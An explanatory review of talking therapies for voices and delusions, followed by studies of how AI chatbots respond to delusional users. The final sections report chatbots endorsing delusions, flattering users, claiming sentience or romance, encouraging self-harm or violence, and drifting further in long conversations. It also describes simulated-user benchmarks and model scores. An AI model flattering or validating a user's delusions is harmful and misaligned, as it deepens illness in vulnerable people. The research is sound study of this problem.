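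Attention from a therapist probably isn't the whole explanation. After 12 weeks, AVATAR therapy had worked better than an equal amount of counselling, though its therapists were more experienced. In COMMAND, therapy made voices seem less powerful and patients less likely to obey them, as intended, but it didn't reduce distress more than usual treatment did. If patients had benefited only from kindness and company, their distress should have fallen more. This evidence isn't conclusive either, because regular sessions may also have helped therapists spot danger early.

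A clearer test would randomly assign patients to talk to an avatar, talk to an empty chair or have counselling that doesn't address the voice, with the same therapists and number of sessions in each group. Researchers could measure fear, power and acceptance every week to see which changed first. Until someone runs such a trial, a clinic that can't afford the software has good reason to offer structured work on voices without it, though there is no good evidence that patients would do equally well.

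## What happens when a delusion is argued with, played along with or tested?

A therapist can speak as a voice, but a delusion has no speaker, so the therapist has to respond to the claim itself. They can argue against it, go along with it or help the patient test whether it is true. The studies of arguing and going along are very small, and most are old. Testing has much better evidence, but trials of it also show that patients can improve a great deal when a friendly person mostly talks to them about something else.

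### Arguing

*The measurement and modification of delusional behaviour* (Chadwick, 1989) describes a 1978 study in which Milton, Patwa and Hafner tested the common assumption that confronting a delusion makes it stronger. The 16 patients had held organised delusions for at least five years and had no other major disturbance. Each patient rated ten delusional ideas from 0 (definitely not true) to 8 (absolutely certain). The researchers then randomly assigned the patients to five weekly sessions of either confrontation or "belief modification".

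In the confrontation sessions, the therapist started with the patient's most strongly held ideas and kept denying them, politely but firmly. One argument was that patients must be mistaken or they would not be in hospital. In the modification sessions, the therapist started with the least strongly held ideas, avoided disagreeing where possible and discussed other explanations. Therapists in both groups changed the subject if the patient became too agitated.

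Seven patients in each group completed all the measures. After five sessions, average conviction had fallen slightly in both groups, but the falls could have been due to chance. Six weeks later, it had fallen further in the modification group, and significantly more than in the confrontation group. Four of the seven confronted patients were more convinced at the end of the sessions than at the start, while nobody in the modification group ended the study more convinced. Three of the confronted patients also had worse psychiatric symptoms overall after treatment, and two of them were still worse six weeks later.

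This is the best evidence that arguing backfires, but it is weak. By a rough calculation, a split of four against none in groups this small would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Average conviction in the confrontation group also fell slightly, so although four members became more convinced, the other three's conviction must have fallen by more in total. The two treatments differed in more than tone, because the confrontational therapist began with the patient's most firmly held belief. Confrontation may have failed because the therapist contradicted the patient, or because he started with the belief that was hardest to shift.

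The modification sessions followed rules that Watts, Powell and Austin had drawn up in 1973. They worried about psychological reactance, in which people who feel pushed to give up a belief defend it harder. They advised therapists to start with the weakest beliefs, ask patients only to consider an alternative, question the evidence rather than the belief, and get patients to voice the arguments against it. Two of their three patients first had six sessions of muscle relaxation, which did not reduce their conviction. Six sessions of belief modification then reduced it from 2.6 to 1.9 for one man and from 1.6 to 0.9 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 4.

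Arguing doesn't always fail. In 1959 Shapiro and Ravenette treated a man who believed that an association of people was punishing him for his pacifism and his sexual history. They tried to show him that this was plainly false and a sign of illness. At the start he rated eight paranoid statements as definitely true, and after 16 interviews, half of them about these beliefs, he rated none that way. But he was only one patient, and he might have improved without the interviews. *Delusions*, an article published in 1982, proposed that the value of confrontation depends on how understandable the belief is given the patient's life, how firmly the patient holds it, how far it has developed, and the diagnosis. This was only a suggestion, but it is plausible, since someone who already half doubts a belief may welcome a plain answer.

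Psychiatrists still challenge delusions in ordinary practice. Zangrilli and colleagues recorded 14 meetings in Rome, and patients often became defensive when psychiatrists questioned their logic, according to the review *Addressing Delusions in Women and Men with Delusional Disorder*. The review suggests gentler approaches, such as explaining that the stress of a divorce can cause breathing problems, but psychiatrists explained a physical symptom this way in only one of the meetings.

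### Rewarding patients for ordinary talk

In the 1960s and 1970s, behavioural psychologists instead saw delusional talk as a habit that other people keep going by responding to it. Ayllon and Haughton (1964) worked with a woman with schizophrenia who said she was the Queen. For a time, staff showed interest and gave her small rewards such as cigarettes when she talked this way, and ignored her ordinary remarks. Then they did the opposite. Her talk about being the Queen increased in the first phase and decreased in the second.

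Liberman and colleagues (1973) interviewed four patients several times a day and ended each interview as soon as the patient said something delusional. The longer a patient had talked rationally, the more time they earned that evening to chat with a favourite member of staff over snacks. The amount of rational talk before the first delusional remark rose by 200 to 600%.

Wincze, Leitenberg and Agras (1972) compared two methods in ten patients with paranoid schizophrenia. In one, the therapist asked questions likely to draw out the delusion and corrected delusional answers. This reduced delusional talk about half the time but upset three patients, which fits the worry about confrontation. In the other, patients who gave non-delusional answers earned tokens they could exchange for goods and privileges. This reduced delusional talk in seven of the nine patients who tried it.

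None of this shows that anyone stopped believing. Wincze and colleagues found that the improvement mostly stayed in the setting where patients received the corrections or tokens. If a patient had stopped believing that enemies were following him, he should have stopped saying so on the ward as well. The simpler explanation is that patients learned when to keep quiet. A woman who loses her audience whenever she mentions the throne has a good reason to change the subject, even if she still believes it is hers.

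Later research also suggests that belief and attention to the belief can change separately. Chadwick describes a study by Brett-Jones, Garety and Hemsley (1987), who questioned nine patients every week for up to six months. One patient remained highly convinced throughout, even though the delusion came to take up much less of their thinking and interfere much less with their life. Such a change is valuable because a person who talks less about a delusion may find it easier to keep friends or a job. But a clinician who goes only by what a patient says may wrongly assume that a patient who has stopped mentioning a delusion has recovered.

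The experiment with the "Queen" also suggests a risk in listening. If other people show interest only in the delusion, the patient may talk about little else. But therapists who examine delusions also spend hours discussing them, and their patients tend to become less convinced, so how the listener responds probably matters more than how often the delusion comes up.

### Three men who each believed they were Christ

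In 1959 the social psychologist Milton Rokeach tried confronting delusional patients with other patients whose beliefs contradicted theirs. He had read about two women sharing a room in a psychiatric hospital who each believed she was the Virgin Mary. One of them recovered after they talked. According to an article in Slate, he reasoned that because the Bible allows for only one Son of God, a man who believed he was Jesus should find it deeply unsettling to meet another man who believed the same.

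Rokeach found three such men and brought them together at Ypsilanti State Hospital in Michigan, as Diski (2011) describes in *The Three Christs of Ypsilanti*, a London Review of Books essay named after Rokeach's 1964 book. Clyde was 70, Joseph was 58 and Leon was not yet 40. Clyde and Joseph had been in institutions for decades. The men met Rokeach and a research assistant every day, and after a few months they had their own sitting room, where they ate together and did simple jobs.

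The men quarrelled over who was the real Christ, at times violently, but none of them concluded that he was mistaken. They faced strong evidence against their delusions every day, but each could explain the others without doubting himself. They said the others were mental patients, which was true, or were dead and being operated by machines. Leon eventually gave himself a new name, which spared him some of the arguments, but he kept his grand beliefs about himself.

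Rokeach then switched from confronting the delusions to endorsing them. According to Dangerous Minds, a culture blog, the researchers wrote letters to Leon as "Madame Yeti Woman", whom he believed to be his wife, declaring her love and suggesting small changes to his routine. They also wrote to Joseph as the head of the hospital, advising changes that might help him recover. Both men engaged with the letters at first, but the correspondence soon ended once the letters began to challenge their beliefs more than was comfortable.

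The letters resembled AVATAR therapy, except that Leon did not know who was writing to him. He took each letter as new evidence that his wife existed, so the letters could influence his habits only by strengthening the delusion that made him heed them.

After two years, the men went back to their wards unchanged, according to *Three Christs of Ypsilanti*, a later account of the study. Rokeach came to regret the experiment. He wrote that it had cured none of the three men but "did cure me" of the godlike delusion that he could change them by arranging their lives. He also came to think he had had no right to try. The study can't show that confrontation or deception never works, because it had no comparison group and involved only three men, who had been ill for years. It is stronger as a warning about method, because the men couldn't agree to a deception that depended on their not knowing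 about it.

### The physicist with an empire in space

A famous case seems to point the other way. In "The Jet-Propelled Couch", a chapter of *The Fifty-Minute Hour* (1955), the American psychoanalyst Robert Lindner describes a research physicist he calls Kirk Allen. Allen believed he spent part of his life ruling an empire on other planets. He had documented the empire in thousands of typed pages, with maps, star charts and family trees.

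Conventional analysis helped Allen understand where the fantasy had come from, but he didn't give it up. Lindner then joined him in it. He studied the records until he knew them almost as well as Allen did, and talked about the empire as if it were real. When he found inconsistencies, such as distances on the star charts that didn't agree, he pressed Allen to resolve them. Lindner became so absorbed that he began to worry about his own state of mind. Then Allen confessed that he had stopped believing in the empire weeks earlier. He had kept up the pretence because he felt Lindner wanted him to.

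Lindner thought that a delusion like this has room for only one person, and that his arrival had forced Allen out. Allen recovered after Lindner endorsed his delusion, so endorsement doesn't always make a delusion permanent. But we can't tell whether the endorsement caused the recovery, because Allen had already had a long analysis and might have lost interest anyway. Unlike a chatbot that simply agrees, Lindner also kept looking for errors, which seems closer to examining the delusion than endorsing it. Having to repair the story over and over may have made it harder to believe.

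Allen was also an unusual patient. He held a demanding scientific job, and his empire gave him more pleasure than fear. The only account of his treatment comes from the therapist, who disguised the details and was telling a good story. A therapist whose patient became more deluded after such an experiment would have been less likely to publish it.

Allen confessed that for weeks he had gone on describing his empire to please his therapist, though he no longer believed in it. Patients in the reward experiments may have done the reverse and stopped saying things they still believed. In both situations, the listener had welcomed one kind of talk more than another and could no longer tell from the conversation what the patient believed.

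### How CBT examines a delusion

Therapists using CBT avoid taking a side at the start. Its use with delusions goes back to 1952, when the American psychiatrist Aaron Beck treated a man who had held elaborate persecutory beliefs for years. The man gave them up completely, mostly through questioning and testing, according to the review *Cognitive therapy for the treatment of delusions*. Later therapists made this method more systematic.

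The therapist first builds trust, which can take several sessions because a patient who suspects everyone may also suspect the therapist. The therapist and patient then agree on a problem to work on, which need not be the delusion. A patient who would never come to therapy to be proved wrong may come for help with feeling frightened.

*Cognitive therapy for delusions in schizophrenia* (Cather, Penn and colleagues, 2021) describes habits of mind that may keep a delusion going, including paying too much attention to threats and gathering too little information before reaching a conclusion. The therapist and patient next list the evidence, with the therapist asking what the patient saw or heard, when it happened and what else it could mean. The patient needs another explanation that takes the experience seriously, because being told "you imagined it" leaves him with the same experience and no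 explanation for it.

Finally, the patient and therapist test the explanations in the world. A test is useful only if the explanations predict different results, and the two have to agree beforehand on what each result would mean. Otherwise the patient can explain away whatever happens, as the three men in Ypsilanti did.

Chadwick describes a 1977 case in which Johnson, Ross and Mastria treated a 37-year-old man who believed that a "warm form" had twice had sex with him. They told him that his experience was real and arranged with him to check for the form with an electrical sensor the next time it came. When he reported it, the sensor registered nothing for 15 minutes, but the staff saw that he was moving his legs in a way that could produce the sensation. They explained this to him, and suggested that shame and having few male friends to talk to had made him more likely to believe a supernatural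 explanation. He accepted this, and over six months of follow-up he attributed similar sensations to his own body, even when relatives suggested spirits.

Therapists usually track progress by asking how strongly the patient believes the delusion, from 0 to 100%. They need several ratings before therapy starts, because conviction can change without it and they might otherwise mistake that change for an effect of therapy. Garety followed two patients for ten weeks without trying to change their beliefs. One of them went from calling two of his three delusions definitely true to calling them definitely false. An increase in his medication may have been the reason.

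### An invented example with conviction ratings

Suppose Martin has CBT with Anna instead of AVATAR therapy. Over three weeks, he rates his belief between 85 and 95%. Anna says she can't know who is outside, but she can see how exhausting it is to be on guard all day.

They write down his evidence. The voice warns him every day, he hears footsteps on the stairs at night, and a white van is often parked across the road. They also write down what doesn't fit, including that nobody has come to his door in four years. Martin says this is because he stays in. Anna agrees that this is possible and points out that he can't find out by staying in.

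Together they work out another explanation, that the street is ordinary and that the voice and poor sleep make it feel dangerous. Martin thinks this is 20% likely. His first test is to open the curtains for ten minutes at three set times a day and write down who is there. He expects to see the same men each time, but he sees 14 different people, and the driver of the van carries tools into a neighbour's house.

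Next, Martin and Anna walk to the corner shop. They have checked that the route is reasonably safe, since a mugging would harm him and prove nothing about the people he fears. Martin predicts that someone will approach him within five minutes. Nobody does, but he decides that they held back because Anna was there. Anna doesn't argue but asks what would test that idea, and he suggests going alone.

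| Stage | "People are waiting to hurt me" | "The street is ordinary and the voice makes it feel dangerous" |
|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 90% | Not yet considered |
| After listing the evidence | 85% | 20% |
| After watching the street | 75% | 30% |
| After the walk with Anna | 75% | 30% |
| After the first walk alone | 55% | 45% |
| After two nights without sleep | 70% | 35% |
| After four more walks alone | 40% | 60% |

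These numbers are invented. They are deliberately uneven because real conviction rises and falls, and a test can fail to change a belief if the patient can explain away the result. Martin finishes treatment with 40% conviction, still thinking his fear may be justified. He also does his own shopping, which may matter more to him than losing the remaining conviction.

### Is it the testing, or the company?

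Early trials of CBT couldn't separate the effect of the technique from that of the therapist's attention. A review, *Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Schizophrenia*, notes that these trials were fairly small and didn't compare CBT with another talking treatment. Researchers therefore compared CBT with befriending, in which a therapist acts as a good friend might and mostly sticks to pleasant or neutral subjects such as hobbies and sport.

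Sensky and colleagues (2000) assigned 90 patients whose symptoms had persisted despite medication to either CBT or befriending. Patients had about 19 sessions over nine months. At the end of treatment, both groups had improved by similar amounts. Nine months later, the CBT group was doing better, while the befriending group had lost some of its gains. CBT may have given patients a method they could keep using, as Milton's modification sessions may also have done. But the trial measured symptoms in general, so it doesn't show how much of the later advantage came from examining delusions.

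Freeman, Emsley and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of a theoretically driven cognitive therapy (the Feeling Safe Programme)*, found only one other trial comparing CBT for psychosis with befriending, and it showed no difference at the end of treatment or at 12 months. They thought ordinary CBT was too general and built a treatment specifically for persecutory delusions.

Feeling Safe spends little time on whether the delusion is true. Patients choose from modules on sleep, worry, self-confidence, voices, reasoning, and learning that they are safe enough. In the safety module, they go into situations they fear without using their usual defences. Most patients worked on another module first. Worry was the most common first module, and sleep was the second most common. The safety module was completed by 88% of patients, while only one of the 64 completed the module on reasoning. The idea is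 that patients who have slept and worry less are better able to learn from going into a situation they fear, such as a shop.

The trial, in and around Oxford, included 130 patients who had held a persecutory delusion for at least three months with at least 60% conviction. Almost all were taking antipsychotics. The same nine clinical psychologists delivered both treatments over six months, so a difference in therapists' general skill couldn't explain the result. In befriending, they focused on everyday topics but let patients talk about their fears.

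| Outcome | Feeling Safe | Befriending | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction at the start | 87.1% | 86.4% | |
| Conviction at 6 months | 49.4% | 59.6% | 10.7 points lower (1.6 to 19.8 lower) |
| Conviction at 12 months | 50.2% | 59.4% | 8.4 points lower (17.7 lower to 0.8 higher) |
| Delusion severity at 6 months (0–24) | 11.6 | 14.2 | 2.9 points lower (1.3 to 4.6 lower) |
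| Delusion severity at 12 months (0–24) | 11.6 | 13.5 | 2.1 points lower (0.5 to 3.8 lower) |

Feeling Safe did better on both measures at six months. At 12 months its advantage in severity was still significant, but its advantage in conviction was a little smaller and no longer significant. The researchers had hoped that half of the patients would recover, defined as conviction falling below 50%. At six months 51% of the Feeling Safe group had recovered, compared with 35% of the befriending group, but this difference could have been due to chance.

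The befriended patients' average conviction fell by 27 points in six months, although nobody set out to examine their beliefs. Some of this may be regression to the mean, since the trial admitted only people with high conviction, but there was no untreated group to show how much. Still, a patient who spends a relaxed hour each week with someone who turns out to be harmless gets some evidence about other people, even if they talk about football rather than the patient's beliefs.

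Freeman and colleagues describe the effects of Feeling Safe as the largest ever seen for persistent delusions, with effect sizes of 0.86 for conviction and 1.20 for severity. Both figures divide the difference between the groups by the spread of scores at the start, which was unusually narrow because everyone had to be at least 60% convinced to join. Using the spread at six months instead gives roughly 0.34 and 0.55. The effect size of CBT on delusions is usually about 0.3, and most CBT trials have used an easier comparison than befriending. Feeling Safe is probably an advance, but a smaller one than the headline figures suggest.

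The two treatments were not perfectly matched, either. Feeling Safe patients had about 20 hours of therapy on average, compared with 15 hours for befriending, and their therapists also texted and called them between sessions. Freeman, who led the development of Feeling Safe, helped supervise both treatments. But patients found the two about equally credible after their first session, so disappointment at being given befriending is less likely to explain the result.

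It is also unclear why Feeling Safe worked. When the researchers analysed possible explanations one at a time, a reduced sense of vulnerability accounted for 98% of the effect on conviction, and greater willingness to accept that one might be mistaken accounted for 94%. These percentages overlap, so they can't be added together. Accepting that one might be mistaken is also close to being less convinced, so it may be the same change measured twice. Less use of safety behaviours explained only 11%. Patients in both groups had dropped many of these behaviours by six months, and the difference between the groups was small and not significant. This fits poorly with the treatment's focus on dropping them, although Feeling Safe patients may have learned more from doing so.

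The trial found no sign that engaging with the delusion was more dangerous than mostly leaving it alone. Over 12 months, 16 Feeling Safe patients had 53 adverse events, such as hospital admissions, and 20 befriended patients had 68. An independent reviewer judged none of them related to the treatments. But the patients, like those in the avatar trials, had the support of a mental health team, and the trial was too small to rule out a rare harm.

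### Testing a fear in a virtual supermarket

Real-world tests are hard to arrange because a therapist can't ask strangers on a bus to stare at a patient, or tell them to stop when the patient has had enough. In the Danish Face Your Fears trial, therapists used a virtual reality headset instead. They sat in the same room and talked to the patient throughout, unlike in automated versions of such therapy. *Virtual reality-based versus standard cognitive behavioral therapy for paranoia in schizophrenia* (Jeppesen, Vernal and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

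Patients could enter a bus, a café, a park, a shopping street or a supermarket. The therapist adjusted the number of people, how much eye contact they made and the noise level. Patients could try a conversation or see what happened when they dropped their defences. Martin might start in an almost empty supermarket and, a few weeks later, stand in a crowded one while a shopper looked straight at him. He would know that the shopper wasn't real, so he could learn more from the test about his own reactions than about the people in his street.

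The researchers assigned patients to ten sessions of either virtual reality therapy or ordinary CBT for paranoia, and analysed data from 254 of them. Average scores for persecutory ideas, on a scale from 16 to 80, fell from 41.1 in both groups to 29.7 with virtual reality and 30.8 with ordinary CBT. The effect size for the difference was 0.04, which is negligible. The groups' scores were still similar six months after treatment.

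This happened even though the virtual reality patients spent more time facing their fears and rated the quality of that practice more highly. One possible reason is that therapists set homework for the ordinary CBT patients but only encouraged the others to try similar things between sessions. Jeppesen and colleagues didn't record how much homework anyone did, but an hour in a real supermarket may help as much as several in a virtual one. Another possibility is that many patients had little room to improve further. They could join with a total paranoia score of just 40 on a scale that starts at 32, and by the end the average patient scored about the same as people with non-psychotic mental health problems.

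A smaller trial in the Netherlands and Belgium, *Virtual-reality cognitive behavior therapy versus cognitive behavior therapy for paranoid ideation*, gave 98 patients up to 16 sessions and measured paranoia by prompting them to answer questions during their daily lives. Virtual reality reduced paranoia more than ordinary CBT by the end of treatment, with an effect size of 0.62, but not three months later. Only 56 patients supplied enough answers for the main analysis, and the trial's other measures of paranoia showed no advantage. Together the two trials suggest that virtual reality is a reasonable alternative to ordinary CBT for paranoia, but not a clearly better one.

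In the Danish trial, similar numbers of patients were admitted to hospital during treatment, 17 in the virtual reality group and 15 in the ordinary CBT group. Over the whole study there were two suicide attempts in the virtual reality group and eight in the CBT group. The researchers linked none of the attempts to taking part. Seven people gave up treatment because they were too afraid to travel to the clinic, even by taxi.

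Neither trial can show how much patients would have improved without therapy. The best clue comes from an earlier trial, cited by Jeppesen and colleagues, in which a similar virtual reality treatment reduced persecutory ideas moderately (effect size 0.70) compared with a waiting list. The Danish team also examined what changed alongside paranoia but, as *Potential Mechanisms of Change in Virtual Reality-based Cognitive Behavioural Therapy* (2026) acknowledges, took no measurements during treatment, so it can't tell which change came first.

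## What do general AI assistants do when a user brings them a delusion?

A person who would never mention a delusion to a psychiatrist can type it into a general assistant at any hour. The reply depends heavily on the model. In tests published in 2026, some models endorsed delusions in more than half of their replies, while others did so in fewer than 5%. Even one of the best models did worse in long conversations.

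Whether such replies make anyone ill is harder to establish. Researchers have read the conversations of people who reported harm and searched patients' medical records, but this evidence can't show what would have happened to those people without the chatbot. Other researchers have sent the same delusional messages to many models, which allows a fair comparison of the replies but doesn't show how they affect people.

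### Chat logs from people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many came through the Human Line Project, which supports people in this position. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

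The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for things that users or chatbots did, such as "chatbot claims to be conscious". There were too many messages to label by hand, so they used a Google model, whose labels agreed with their own 78% of the time on a set of 560 messages. For the most sensitive codes, two researchers checked every message the model had flagged. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts, so the percentages for other codes are approximate.

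Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots ascribed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5% of replies, and claimed or implied sentience in 21.2%. One chatbot told a user that "the architectural shift you've just articulated" was the sort of thing that becomes worth billions. Some form of sycophancy appeared in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, or more than 80% according to the paper's introduction.

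The replies to users in crisis were inconsistent. After a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 10%. After violent thoughts, it discouraged violence in 17% of cases and encouraged the user in 33%. (One passage gives 17% as the figure for encouragement, which looks like a slip.)

After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as it was after other messages. After the chatbot claimed sentience, the rest of the conversation was more than 50% longer. Such messages may keep people talking, but users already attached to the chatbot are also likely both to declare love and to keep talking. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages.

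These logs show that chatbots have endorsed real people's delusions at length. They can't show how often this happens, because the researchers recruited people who reported harm and left out logs with no sign of delusions. The researchers also had no logs from people who had chatted just as much and stayed well.

### Patient records and case reports

Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the electronic records of nearly 54,000 people with mental illness, according to Fortune (2026), for mentions of chatbots, including misspellings such as "ChatJPT". PsyPost reports that they found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes and judged that 38 patients had experienced potentially harmful consequences. The most common was worsening delusions, in 11 patients.

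That is about two in every 10,000 patients screened, but it isn't an estimate of how often chatbots make delusions worse. A case could be counted only if the patient or someone else mentioned the chatbot and a clinician wrote it down, so Østergaard thinks many more cases went unrecorded. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a clear rise over time in notes of this kind, which could mean more harm, more chatbot use or more clinicians asking about it. The count could also be too high, since a clinician who learns that a relapsing patient has been talking to ChatGPT may assume the chatbot contributed when it didn't.

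Østergaard argues that we know enough to say chatbot use is risky for people with severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. That caution is reasonable, but a count of notes can't show whether patients who used chatbots did worse than similar patients who didn't.

*Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) reviewed about 15 cases from published case reports and the press, and found three recurring themes in users' delusions: spiritual or messianic revelations, belief that an AI is sentient or godlike, and romantic attachment to an AI. Users often began with practical tasks and became fixated later. The paper concluded that the evidence suggests that chatbots reinforce delusions, but not that they cause schizophrenia in people who would otherwise have stayed well.

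Hamilton Morrin, the psychiatrist who led that work, also reviewed media reports for The Lancet Psychiatry. According to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *New Study Raises Concerns About AI Chatbots Fueling Delusional Thinking*, AI "might validate or amplify delusional or grandiose content", particularly in people already vulnerable to psychosis. Both reviews depend on which cases journalists chose to report, and journalists tend to choose dramatic ones.

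Individual case reports show how hard it is to identify a cause. Enya Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a London emergency department with grandiose delusions, hearing the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents had found thousands of messages she had exchanged with a chatbot over three months, in which its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a week of cold symptoms and total insomnia, along with confusion and a mild fever, any of which might point to another cause. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians saw the chatbot as one of several interacting factors, not the main cause.

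Some psychiatrists doubt that the published stories are typical. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that what emergency departments and clinics are seeing "seems very different" from what people read in the popular press.

### How many people might this affect?

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which between 24% and 49% of users discussed their mental health with chatbots. Enya Aquilina cites a national survey in which 25% of almost 11,000 teenagers did so. These figures don't show how many of those users had delusions, or whether the conversations made them better or worse.

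The most quoted figure on scale is OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of possible psychosis or mania (reported in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026). ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that month, so this would be roughly 560,000 people a week.

The number is large because ChatGPT has so many users. As a rate, 0.07% is about 1 in 1,400, while about 1 in 345 people worldwide have schizophrenia. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts signs in a week's messages and the other counts people with a diagnosis, many of whom are well in any given week. Even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone's mind, hundreds of thousands of its users would show such signs. Diel and colleagues add that OpenAI's mental health estimates come from its own automated classifiers, which nobody outside the company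 has checked. The estimate still shows that assistants meet this situation constantly, so even a small share of bad replies would reach many people.

### The same delusion sent to different models

To compare models fairly, researchers invent a user and send every model similar messages. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), an early example, tested eight models. Its simulated user moves through four phases. The first delusional ideas appear in turns 4 to 6, and by turns 7 to 9 the user is more certain and more isolated, and treats the chatbot as their only confidant. The test scores how far a model confirms the delusion, how far it helps with something harmful, and whether it directs the user to sources of help. Many of the models confirmed the delusions.

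*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) used the same three scores but added a comparison that earlier tests lacked. It simulated 30 users, based on 40 reported cases, and gave each user two versions of a 16-turn conversation. The user was distressed and deluded in one version and only distressed in the other. Both versions ended with thoughts of suicide, self-harm or harming others, so any difference in scores between them should come mainly from the delusion.

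When users were deluded, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion to some degree in fewer than 5% of turns. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 41%, and three smaller models that anyone can download did so in 53 to 61%. The delusion also made some models less likely to suggest help. In the dangerous final turns, OLMo 3 7B directed users to support at least once in 66% of conversations without a delusion, but in only 22% of those with one. GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B suggested help more often when the user was deluded.

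The weaker models detected the user's distress but didn't act on it when a delusion was present. When the researchers told each model to rate the distress before replying, the ratings were nearly the same with and without the delusion. A model may give a helpline number to a person who says he can't sleep and wants to hurt himself, but if he adds that the pain has a spiritual purpose, the same model may discuss that purpose instead.

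Nicholls and colleagues at the City University of New York and King's College London tested five larger models in December 2025. A researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation. Human raters scored each reply without knowing which model had written it. They used a scale from 0 to 3 for risky behaviours, such as accepting the delusion or adding to it, and for safe ones, such as questioning it or suggesting outside support.

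| Model | Average risk (0–3) | Average safety (0–3) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

The assistants' replies to Lee differed sharply. When he proposed cutting off his family to focus on his "mission", Grok gave him a plan that included blocking their texts and changing his phone number. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports that when he wanted a letter explaining the simulation to his family, Gemini warned that they might try to medicate him or lock him up. GPT-5.2 declined to present the simulation as real and offered to help with a different letter, saying that his thoughts had become frightening and that he couldn't cope alone.

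Nicholls and colleagues think Grok tended to treat strange messages as invitations to write fiction together. But Lee believed what he was saying, so the replies endorsed his delusion.

### Replaying real conversations

Invented users may be easier to handle than real ones, whose delusions come mixed up with jokes, work problems and private history. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) therefore used the chat logs of 18 people who had reported harm. It gave each model up to 20 messages of real conversation and scored the model's next reply. Before the following turn, it replaced that reply with the original chatbot's, so the model never continued from its own replies.

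The researchers tested 16 models, two of them at more than one setting. The table shows seven of the models, with the original chatbots' replies for comparison.

| Model | Endorsed the delusion | Claimed or implied sentience | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85% | 81% | 28% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62% | 66% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 56% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 45% | 30% |
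| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 50% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12% | 27% | 47% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 24% | 52% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 14% | 70% |

For each behaviour, the researchers picked conversations in which the original chatbot had shown it, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. This selection also explains part of the improvement over the original replies. GPT-4o wrote most of the originals, yet it did much better when the researchers ran it again, much as patients who join a trial at their worst tend to improve.

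The ranking is more useful than the percentages, though it may have its own bias. GPT-5.1, which is closely related to the top-ranked model, scored the replies. Its labels agreed reasonably well with human raters' in earlier checks, but a judge from another company would have been more reassuring. OpenAI and Google both helped fund the work, and Google's models did fairly badly.

Newer models were not always better. GPT-4 Turbo endorsed delusions in 19% of replies, its successor GPT-4o in 37%, and GPT-5.4 in 1%. Claude Opus 4.7 did no better than the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5, and it expressed romantic interest more often (31% against 11%). Longer reasoning before the reply made little difference. In one case, a Qwen model wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that "within the narrative, I am 'alive'" through the user's love. Nicholls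 and colleagues saw Grok confuse fiction with belief in the same way.

Many of the models in these tests are out of date. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026, so its results are mainly useful for understanding past cases. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20. None of the tests includes the models that the main developers released in autumn 2026. Earlier versions had an uneven record, so the newer ones are not necessarily safer.

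### What happens as the conversation gets longer

A model's reply depends on the whole conversation so far, up to a length limit. The first version of ChatGPT could take in about 3,000 words, while some recent models can handle hundreds of thousands. This means a delusion can now influence replies for weeks, rather than only for a few exchanges.

Nicholls and colleagues tested the models by giving them Lee's messages with no earlier conversation, after 50 turns, and after all 116 turns of a chat in which GPT-5 had gradually accepted the simulation and taken on the persona of a conscious being called Anima. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 to 1.50 and then 2.12. It told Lee that it had no emotions or consciousness when it had no history, but called itself "an emergent mind" after 116 turns. Gemini's replies also became riskier, while Grok's were risky from the start.

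By contrast, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 responded more safely after the long history. They often took responsibility for the earlier replies and used the relationship to urge Lee towards help. Another model had written those replies, but nothing in the conversation showed this. These results are encouraging, but they come from one invented conversation and, in nearly every case, a single reply to each message.

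In DelusionEval, GPT-5.4 was the best performer among the large models, but it failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of the relevant replies with no more than the usual 20 messages. With 350 earlier messages from the same conversation added, the figure rose to 41.1%. Each extra 100 messages also raised the rate of delusional behaviours, such as endorsing the belief or claiming sentience, by about four percentage points, after allowing for how often the earlier replies had shown them.

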